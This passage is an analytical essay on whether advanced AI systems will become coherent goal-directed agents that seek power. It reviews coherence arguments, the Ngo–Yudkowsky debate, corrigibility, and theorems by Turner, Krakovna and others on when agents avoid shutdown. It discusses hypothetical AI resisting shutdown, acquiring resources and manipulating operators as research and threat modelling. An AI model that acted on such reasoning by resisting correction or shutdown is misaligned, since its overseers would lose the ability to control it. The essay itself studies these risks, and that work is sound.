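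To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. If the preferences are among three rare minerals, only someone who has the minerals can exploit them, and that person may find it easier to lie about the minerals' quality, which works just as well on an agent with coherent preferences. But an agent with circular preferences among three cities it often visits may keep travelling from one to the next even if no one is trying to exploit it. Optimization is therefore likely to remove faults that arise in everyday work, but less likely to remove those that only a carefully chosen sequence of offers would reveal.

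Suppose two versions of an assistant differ only in that one has circular preferences among three holiday resorts. If no training task involves all three resorts, both get the same score, so training favours neither. The fault might disappear anyway if it has the same cause as faults that do lower the score. An assistant that learns to give every destination a single rating, because this helps it plan business trips, will probably lose its circular preferences about resorts too. Whether untested faults disappear therefore depends on how general the system's method of comparison is, which we can't determine from the money pump argument.

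An agent that could repair itself might also fail to do so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary of the debate whose main author is Grace, lists four conditions, all of which an agent would generally have to meet:

- It can detect the fault, which may be a logical relationship among preferences that it has no direct way to inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
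- The prospect of the loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since each exchange was good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it could be so weak as to be often irrelevant.

Repairing preferences also has drawbacks besides the computation it takes. Developers could instead spend the effort on making the system better at mathematics or finance. And the agent may object to the repair, given its present preferences. Suppose the traveller designs a successor that ranks San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley third. The successor will pay for a taxi from Berkeley to San Jose. But the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so would regard this as paying to end up somewhere worse. Any other consistent ranking of the three cities would also reverse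 at least one of the traveller's preferences.

Some successful organizations have never made the repair. Three directors of a company might rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even when each director's ranking is consistent. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Either the cycles rarely do them much harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Grace also observes that people still make incoherent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She considers this weak evidence about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took human evolution and culture much longer.

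### Less incoherence without a single goal

Even strong optimization pressure may not turn an agent into an expected-utility maximizer. The traveller in the taxi loop could rank the three cities, take at most one taxi a day, or refuse to return to a city on the same trip. Any of these would prevent or greatly reduce the losses, but only the ranking would make the traveller's preferences among the cities consistent. Once a simple rule has stopped most of the losses, there is much less pressure to fix the preferences themselves.

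The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that capable systems will probably never have one fixed utility function that governs everything they do. It says that people and animals have many values, each of which influences decisions only in some contexts, and that trained networks seem to be similar. A commenter added that such an agent may still remove conflicts it notices among its values, but wouldn't want to become a utility maximizer in every respect, because that would mean changing itself in ways its present values oppose. For example, someone who loves both dogs and diamonds may learn not to waste money that could buy more of either, without working out how many diamonds a dog is worth in every situation.

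Another commenter replied that such agents could leave themselves alone and still build something else that is a coherent optimizer, just as people are already building AI systems with minds very different from their own. The post's author answered that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximizer directly. Developers can only search for systems that perform well, and the author doubts that such a search produces maximizers. The commenter thought this obstacle was temporary, because anyone can put a system inside a loop that generates plans, scores them and carries out the best one. The design would be inefficient, but someone determined enough could improve it. If the commenter is right, coherent systems could eventually appear because someone chose to build them, even if optimization pressure never makes existing systems coherent.

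So the losses are a reason to expect more capable systems to have fewer inconsistencies that cause losses and are easy to notice, but not a reason to expect the rest to disappear. Grace herself doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is.

### What coherence would tell us

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even if a system became perfectly coherent, we couldn't infer from this alone that it would behave as if it had a goal in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to exactly the twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the traveller might enjoy the round trip, and would then be no more exploited than a tourist who flies to Paris and back. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply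 goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace makes two replies. First, Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while a prediction needs only probabilities. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling out any others. Second, an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

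She gives the example of an assistant that buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week but can't go to the morning classes, so the extra dollar buys nothing. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants the owner to have a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards, and both it and its makers have a reason to change it.

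Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones might give up fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade it back for ten and lose five. She thinks the agent is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of about twelve than to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades. She doesn't consider Thornley's rule, which offers another solution. After giving up fifteen blue balls for a red one, the agent could refuse to trade it back for ten, without ever settling on a single rate.

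Grace's second reply requires an agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour, and it is hard to say what those would be in a neural network. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off once the argument ends. The comparison makes sense because we already know what it is for a person to want something. Grace admits that she isn't sure when a feature inside an AI system should count as a preference. She suggests that it should tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, but this again describes behaviour.

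Coherence is also difficult to define for behaviour over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences that an agent has at one moment among hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. An observer of a real agent sees a series of different choices made with incomplete information. If the agent's preferences are about whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories that contain round trips, and no series of actions is incoherent. If they are only about the state of the world at each moment, the definition excludes some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened. States also never recur exactly. The traveller who returns to Berkeley is older and remembers the journey, so the last choice differs slightly from the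 first. We can call the traveller incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't matter.

One way to judge coherence is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference matters to whatever is doing the optimizing. No developer is likely to care whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so we can treat all such sequences as the same outcome. We can then no longer explain the twitching with a utility function that ranks one sequence above the others. Reinforcement learning often works this way. If developers score a system by how much money it has at the end of a task, training will penalize circular taxi rides, even if those rides maximize some utility function. This answers the objection that coherence is an empty idea, but only by adding an assumption about what developers reward.

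The prediction that coherent agents will seek resources and resist shutdown depends largely on the assumption that they care about results in the world. A system that values every chess game it wins equally, no matter when or where it wins, can gain by acquiring more computers and making sure that nobody switches it off, if it plans well. A system that always prefers whichever option is labeled "A" can be just as coherent, but it may do nothing more worrying than pick that option each time it has a choice. To predict which of the two a future system will resemble, we need to know whether the abilities that make it useful also require it to care about results in the world.

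## Whether solving hard problems requires consequentialist planning

A second argument for convergence holds that some problems are so unfamiliar, and take so many steps, that a system can solve them only by searching for actions that lead to the desired result. Developers want AI systems to solve such problems, so training will favour systems that search in this way. The abilities that make a system useful would then also make it act as though it cares about results. This argument doesn't depend on anyone exploiting an agent's inconsistencies.

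Writers on AI safety call this kind of search consequentialist cognition, which means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing how well those results serve a goal. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics. An engineer reasons this way when they consider a cheap foundation for a bridge, foresee that a flood would undermine it, and choose a deeper one.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the more optimistic of the two, debated the argument with Yudkowsky in 2021, in a long online conversation moderated by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky said that he spent so long on the subject because other people disputed it, and that it wasn't especially central to his views.

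### Why habits run out

Yudkowsky argued that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. He used this to explain why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. To get good results from fixed rules, someone would have to write a rule for every situation that might arise. A system that looks at its situation and searches for an action that works doesn't need most of those rules.

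Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, compares a driver who memorizes turns with one who learns the map. In a town with 20 destinations, the first driver has to memorize 380 trips, one from each destination to every other. A new destination adds 40 trips to memorize, but the second driver only has to learn where it is. If a road closes, the second driver can also find another route.

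The change from habits to planning can be gradual. *The Road to Wanting* describes digger wasps that drag a cricket to their burrow, inspect the burrow, then pull the cricket in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away during the inspection forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Even a slight ability to abandon a failing routine is useful, so selection can favour it long before anything like human planning exists.

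The longer a task is, the more a system needs to correct its mistakes. If a system makes a mistake that would ruin the task in 1 per cent of its steps, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Carl Shulman, commenting on a later part of Ngo and Yudkowsky's exchange, suggested that lower error rates per step could bring disproportionate gains in fields such as engineering and management. To repair a mistake, a system has to compare its current state with its goal, which is already a simple way of pursuing a result.

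Yudkowsky also argued that the ability to plan will extend beyond the tasks that produced it. If developers train a system to drive red cars expertly, it will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, whether or not the developers want that. Evolution favoured people who could chip flint and outwit their rivals, and the same abilities later let people build nuclear power stations. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and he expects training to find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

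In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to medicine. They concede that good intuitions and a few simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease. They think cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, though they aren't sure. They think that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system, and they expect AI systems to become more driven as companies demand solutions to harder problems. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes despite obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

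A system may also pursue something other than what its developers trained it to do. People who sought out hot meals and attractive mates had more descendants, but they wanted the meals and the mates themselves, and eventually people invented birth control. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that success at long tasks requires pursuing some target, but not necessarily the one that training rewarded.

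Yudkowsky's claim was about which designs training is likely to find first, which is weaker than claiming that hard problems *require* consequentialist cognition. When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI will need a general search to solve very difficult tasks, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary in every possible design. He thought a system might prove a famous mathematical conjecture by combining a huge number of shallow, memorized patterns with a lot of search. He considered science more dangerous than mathematics because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them.

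### Plans that work like laser light

Yudkowsky compared good reasoning to a laser, whose light waves are in step with one another, which keeps the beam narrow and strong over a long distance. Soares developed the comparison for plans. In a plan that "lases", the parts work together towards the same result. A clumsy plan might trade five oranges for two apples, then trade the two apples for four oranges, which wastes an orange even if nobody exploits the plan.

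Nothing inside the planner has to enforce this. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person who does a long calculation correctly reaches a true statement about the numbers, although nothing in their head checks it against every number. They only have to follow a local rule at each step. He thinks training can similarly remove conflicts between parts of a system one at a time, until the system is an imperfect, limited version of an expected-utility maximizer.

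Soares used the comparison to explain why a powerful planner might resist correction. A plan that will get a bridge built in a wide range of circumstances has to cope with floods, strikes and late deliveries, just as a laser would need refocusing in fog and redirecting around mirrors. If the council cancels the project, that is one more obstacle. We want the planner to work around the strike but give way to the council, and the goal of getting the bridge built gives it no reason to treat them differently. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, in many ways runs contrary to everything else developers train for.

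The obvious remedy of giving a plan full marks whether the bridge gets built or the council cancels it gives the planner a stake in the council's decision. If it is easier to get a bridge cancelled than built, the best plan is to persuade the council to cancel. Yudkowsky described a workshop that spent several days looking for a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so, and said that every suggestion failed. He also said that such exercises have to take place within expected-utility theory, so these failures are weaker evidence about agents outside it, such as those with Thornley's preferential gaps.

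The laser comparison describes plans better than planners. An engineering firm can produce a coherent plan to build a bridge for one client and a coherent plan to demolish one for another. Soares accepts this, and summarizes Yudkowsky as holding that the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition. Soares intends this as a warning that a sufficiently effective plan is dangerous whatever produced it. But it also implies that we can't infer from a system's excellent plans that the system has one goal of its own.

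### Danger without a motive

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates the warning with a story about a language model that seems to lack the traits people fear in AI. The model has no wants or memory, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

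In the story, the user doesn't run the program, but the essay considers what might happen if they did. The program might crash or place a large number of orders. Or one copy of the model might find that the copies are badly coordinated and write a better version of the program. The copies run by that version might improve it further, until together they form a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips. The model had no goal of building an agent, and nobody trained it to build one. It was good at answering questions, and building an agent is a good answer to how to get a lot of something. The essay concludes that the danger comes from optimality, meaning how good the answers are, and that agents are only the means by which optimality does harm.

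Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in the 2021 conversation. He asked people to imagine a paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but it is still dangerous if some of those outputs would kill its operators.

The story needs a model good enough for its program to work, a person willing to run that program, and computers that let it act on the outside world. Developers can intervene at any of these points, and the essay agrees that it is easier to avoid optimizing the wrong thing when there is no agent. The story also gives the limit reply less support than it might seem to, because the language model itself never comes to resemble AIXI. The combination of the model, the program and the computers does, and it pursues paperclips only because the user asked about them.

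### Planning, stable goals and the long run

People who use the argument from difficulty often run three claims together:

- Capable systems can plan.
- They plan towards one stable goal in every context.
- That goal covers the long-run state of the world.

A hypothetical system plans bridges expertly, comparing designs, predicting how each would withstand a flood and revising the weak ones. Once it delivers the plan, it has no further goal, such as getting the bridge built. If someone asks it the next day to plan the bridge's demolition, it does that equally well. Ngo described such a system as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

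| System | Can it plan? | Same goal in every context? | Goal about the long-run state of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge planner | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that tries to win the current game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant that adopts each client's long-term aims | Yes | No | Yes, during each assignment |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difficulty of designing bridges is a good reason to expect the first property. It is also a reason to expect a stable goal within a single task, because a planner that forgot halfway through that the bridge had to carry lorries would fail. But the task doesn't require the planner to have the same goal tomorrow, or to care what happens to the bridge.

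Yudkowsky agreed that a planner for hypothetical situations is a coherent idea and would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent pursuing goals in the real world. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, since a system trained on hypothetical cases needn't end up with goals limited to those cases. He also thought that if someone described the actual world to such a planner and added one line of code to carry out its plans, it would become the dangerous agent without any change to its internal workings. This is a serious practical worry, because adding the line takes so little effort. Still, the goal that the line gives the planner lasts for only one task.

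A plan can also be dangerous to the people who read it. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that in a system able to design nanomachines, even 1 per cent spent thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

An AI system can also be dangerous without the second property, having the same goal in every context. If a client tells the assistant in the table to keep a bridge standing for a century, the assistant has a reason to secure money and avoid being switched off for as long as the assignment lasts, even if another copy of it is planning to demolish a bridge somewhere else.

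### Bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described how an advanced economy could rely on systems like the bridge planner. Many AI services would each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design the bridge, another check the loads and a third order the steel, while people decide what they want. Developing better AI is also a set of such tasks, so even rapid progress wouldn't require a single agent with long-term goals. Together, the services could surpass people at every task without any of them resembling AIXI.

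The difficulty for Drexler's model is coordination. Building a bridge may take five years, and a late delivery in the second year can change the rest of the work. People may slow the project down if they rearrange the work each time, but a service that did it for them would have the job of getting the bridge built and would need to pursue that goal for five years. Soares argued that when people and an AI system repeatedly revise a plan together, the result is still a consequentialist plan, insofar as it works. That seems right, but the people involved can also change the goal or cancel the project, so the model would keep an important safeguard.

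Ngo's own case starts from AI's track record. In a document he wrote for his exchange with Yudkowsky, he observed that systems had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected these problems to need. He expected this to continue until AI systems surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. He also disputed the sharp line between memorizing shallow patterns and general intelligence. He argued that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to memorize more of them, and so it gradually builds a model of the world.

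On this view, humans are a misleading guide to AI, because evolution did little to prepare human brains for science but favoured people who gained power over others. Developers can train a system on science and give it little practice at seeking power. Ngo thought that most of the risk of catastrophe came from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to pursue goals in a rich environment over a long time. He expected this to be a long way off, because feedback on long-term results in the real world arrives slowly and realistic simulations are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that building environments would hold developers back for long, since it is generally easier to set a hard problem than to solve it. He agreed that bounded tasks could make a system safer, but thought that human feedback would add little or nothing to that safety.

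They also disagreed about how far abilities would extend beyond training. Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension, and said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one. For a system trained on one-day tasks, a tenfold extension would mean working coherently for ten days, and a hundredfold one would mean more than three months.

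Ngo's most general criticism was that Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much, and had made the same mistake before about AI self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted he had been surprised by how much AI abilities had grown without self-improvement, but he rejected the broader charge. Soares had also been surprised by how far memorizing shallow patterns had taken language models. He still predicted an abrupt change once systems could make deep, tightly focused plans, while Ngo expected a gradual one. If Ngo is right, AI systems may do advanced research for a long time without pursuing goals the way an ideal agent would.

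### Amodei's objection

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticizes the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for a proof, and he objects mainly to one of its hidden assumptions, that AI models must focus obsessively on one coherent, narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex than this, citing work on introspection and on the personas that models adopt. Amodei still considers power-seeking a real risk and defends a more moderate version of the argument.

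One critic replied that the value of power is a fact about the world, visible in markets, biology and computer security, and doesn't depend on any particular model's psychology. If present models don't seek power, that may simply be because they aren't yet very capable. The critic added that a system that didn't tend to seek power wouldn't be capable enough for what people want from it, and that if someone did build one, someone else could build a stronger system that did. The critic is right that power is useful whatever a model's psychology, but that doesn't show that a system will choose to seek it. The claim that a sufficiently capable system would seek power risks becoming circular, because if we call a system truly capable only once it seeks power, no system can count as an exception.

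A defender of Amodei's position gave the example of an AI programmer writing a piece of software. Taking over the world might slightly improve its chances of finishing, and it may understand the argument for this. But training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written, so it doesn't act on the argument. Similarly, human experts in established fields usually recognize the right move without working backwards from a goal. But reaching the Moon did require working backwards from a goal, and the critic answered that we should look at cut-throat competition with few limits on time or resources, where planning for results matters most.

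Another reply is closer to Amodei's view. It holds that whatever carries out a long and complicated task has to keep its actions aimed at that task, but the same underlying model can serve thousands of customers with different aims. We should then expect a model to be coherent within a run, but not necessarily across runs. This fits the argument from difficulty better than the idea that a model has a single goal. On this view, the worry shifts to very long runs, in which one instance of a model keeps its memory and its assignment for months or years.

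*If anyone builds it everyone dies review part 2* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares that people can still tell an AI to stop or turn off its computers. This is a good objection in the case of the bridge planner, because switching it off after it delivers the plan doesn't interfere with its goal. The objection is weaker for a system in the middle of a ten-year assignment, which couldn't finish if it were switched off. Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the assignment into short tasks and letting people decide after each one whether to continue. But each pause takes time, so a company whose competitors leave their systems running has a reason to skip it.

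## How close to optimal an agent must be for the theory's conclusions to hold

A system halfway through a ten-year assignment will do worse at it if it accepts shutdown, so an ideal agent with that assignment would avoid shutdown however small the loss. A real system falls short of the ideal, and accepting shutdown might be one of the ways it does. Whether the limit reply's third premise is true, that the theory's conclusions hold for systems close to the ideal, therefore depends on how large the loss from shutdown is compared with how far the system falls short.

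### The margin has to exceed the shortfall

An agent is near-optimal within ε if the value it achieves is at most ε below the best possible. This guarantees a particular behaviour only if every policy that lacks the behaviour loses more than ε:

$$V^* - V^*_{\text{without}} > \varepsilon$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value, and $V^*_{\text{without}}$ is the best value achievable without the behaviour.

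Suppose an agent's expected success is 100 if it avoids shutdown and 97 if it accepts. An agent within 5 points of optimal may do either. If accepting shutdown instead lowers expected success to 50, an agent within 5 points of optimal has to avoid it. A perfect agent avoids shutdown in both cases, so studying the perfect agent won't reveal that a near-optimal agent may accept shutdown in the first case but not the second.

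A defender of the limit reply can correctly point out that if the ideal strictly requires a behaviour, a system that keeps improving towards the ideal will eventually have an ε smaller than the margin by which the alternatives fall short. But that margin might be 3 points or a thousandth of a point. If the ideal agent is indifferent between the behaviour and an alternative, no ε is small enough to guarantee the behaviour.

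The condition is harder to meet for rare situations, because they barely affect an average score such as Legg–Hutter's. If someone tries to shut the system down in one assignment out of a hundred, and the system loses 50 points each time it accepts, then always accepting lowers its average by only half a point. An agent within 5 points of optimal could therefore accept shutdown every time. Ruling this out requires the much stronger assumption that the agent is near-optimal in every situation it meets.

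### What optimal policies tend to do

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known theorems about ideal agents whose goals we don't know. It uses a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. The paper defines the power of a state as how much reward an optimal agent could collect starting from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Having money gives an agent power in this sense because money helps with many different goals.

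Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes it best to enter a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. If we swap that state's reward with the reward of a state where the agent could stay while switched on, avoiding shutdown becomes best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, or several counterparts if there are several states to swap with. They conclude that, for most ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the states, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown.

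A small example shows how much the theory's conclusions depend on exact optimality. An agent can go left to an end state or right to a hub, where it can choose any of three other end states. It stays forever in the end state it reaches, and only that state's reward counts. The four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to the hub is optimal in 75 per cent of cases.

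An agent within ε of optimal has to go to the hub only if the best of the three rewards there exceeds the reward on the left by more than ε. If the reward on the left is $x$, the chance of this is $1-(x+\varepsilon)^3$, as long as $x+\varepsilon$ is below 1. Averaging over $x$ gives

$$\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} \left(1-(x+\varepsilon)^3\right) dx = \frac{3}{4} - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon^4}{4}$$

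A similar calculation shows that the agent has to go left with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^4/4$.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Must go to the hub | Must go left | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 6% | 49% |

An agent allowed to fall short of optimal by 0.3 can go either way in about half of all cases. The bias towards the hub remains in the rest, where the agent must go to the hub more than seven times as often as it must go left, compared with three times as often for a perfect agent.

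Adding options behind the hub helps only to a limited extent. With a thousand options, the best reward will almost certainly be close to 1. But the end state on the left has a reward above 0.7 in 30 per cent of cases, and an agent allowed a shortfall of 0.3 may then still choose it.

Whether an agent takes a step matters especially little when the step is reversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states are one step apart in both directions, they give a patient agent almost the same power. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward at each step counts for 1 per cent less than at the step before, the two states differ in power by at most 0.01. An agent that could start acquiring money today therefore loses little by waiting until tomorrow. It may lose a lot by waiting for ever, but a near-optimal agent doesn't have to start at any particular time.

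An agent that is only near-optimal can also seek more power than an optimal one would. Turner and colleagues describe a case where one route gives access to three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The longer route gives more power, since the best of three random rewards averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But it is optimal only a third of the time, when the end state that only it can reach is the best one. An agent that cares about the distant future loses almost nothing by taking the longer route, so a near-optimal agent could take it every time.

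In another of their examples, the choice that gives an optimal agent more power gives a limited agent less. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number of possible actions. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover those actions, so in practice it can reach only one end state by going right. It could improve for a very long time and still have more power if it goes left.

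Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold for suboptimal policies but left the proof to future work. Their theorems also require one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another, which irregular randomness in the environment's behavior can easily prevent.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

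*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the utilities it assigns to outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's simplest example, a Pac-Man player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

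- A maximizer dies in the two arrangements where death has a utility of 10, and survives in the other four.
- A minimizer, which always picks the worst outcome, also dies in two arrangements and survives in four.
- A satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3. It always survives in the two arrangements where death has a utility of 0, and has an even chance of dying in the other four.
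- An agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random dies a third of the time in every arrangement.

None of these agents favours death in more arrangements than it favours survival, so all of them satisfy the theorem, in which ties don't count. According to a caption in the paper, the satisficer strictly favours survival in four arrangements, but the paper's table shows two, with four ties. Averaged over the six arrangements, each of the four agents dies exactly a third of the time. Survival is more common simply because two of the three outcomes require it.

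The result therefore holds even if ε isn't small, but it also doesn't depend on how well the agent pursues its goal. It supports a prediction about power-seeking, but not the claim that capable systems behave like ideal agents.

Competence matters in a different way, because the agent has to be able to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a learning algorithm can explore as far as the sword but gets more reward for the key, the agent it trains may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards will make the agent leave. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards could redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training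 methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward.

They also suggest a direct argument for the third premise. They conjecture that, under fairly mild conditions, a decision procedure that gets closer and closer to one that tends to seek power will have the same tendency after some finite time. They don't estimate how long this would take.

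"Most settings" is also different from "the settings that developers choose". Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would both have produced the behaviour that training rewarded. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

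Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from all the goals consistent with that training. They consider a new situation where the agent can shut down, and prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, where $n$ is the number of states that the agent could reach and keep returning to. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent. The proof requires that the agent cares enough about the future, that no reward is negative, and that no state it can reach from the new situation appeared in training.

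They still assume that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, but in their model an agent can often fall far short of optimal and still have to avoid shutdown. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, while it can collect another state's reward at every step it stays there. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. Staying in a state with a reward of 0.5 is then worth about 50 in total, and shutdown is worth at most 1. An agent could lose 48 of those 50 points and would still have to avoid shutdown to get the remaining 2. At the fork with the hub, by contrast, the agent keeps collecting the reward of whichever end state it reaches, so ending up in the one on the left may be nearly as good as going anywhere else.

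The robustness of the prediction therefore depends on how much the agent loses by shutting down. A system whose goal is to collect rewards for as long as possible loses almost everything, while the bridge planner loses nothing if it shuts down after delivering its design.

### Whether agents pursue what would help them

Several philosophers doubt that these theorems support the prediction that advanced AI will seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that the agent will seek power. Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and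 aren't always willing to sacrifice the others for one.

For example, avoiding shutdown might raise a system's success at its task from 97 to 100, while the system also values obeying its operators at 5 points. It scores 102 by accepting shutdown and 100 by refusing, so it accepts. A defender of the theorems can correctly answer that an ideal agent's utility function already includes all its goals, but then how much the agent gains or loses by avoiding shutdown depends on everything it cares about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that to predict an existential catastrophe, we would have to show that AI systems care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

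In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers an objection like Ngo's, that people desire power because of their particular evolutionary history. He replies that the argument rests on power being useful, wherever an agent's objectives come from. He takes more seriously a version of the objection which says that no one was trying to prevent power-seeking when humans evolved, and that developers who do try might find it fairly easy.

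In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by imagining an agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality alone biases her choices, including towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires. These biases are narrower than a general drive for power.

One objection to his analysis is that it compares individual plans and ignores how many of them share a first step. If a thousand plans begin with acquiring better technology and ten don't, and random desires favour each plan equally often, the best plan will begin with acquiring technology about 99 per cent of the time. In an online exchange about such cases, Gallow distinguished between an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and one that makes a new decision at each stage. He wasn't confident that randomly selected desires would lead most agents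 to gather power early and use it later.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes, and represents ignorance of its goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. He proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals. He also proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. For example, if an agent must choose between a factory and a newspaper, we may be unable to say which gives it more power unless we know what it wants. In such cases, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

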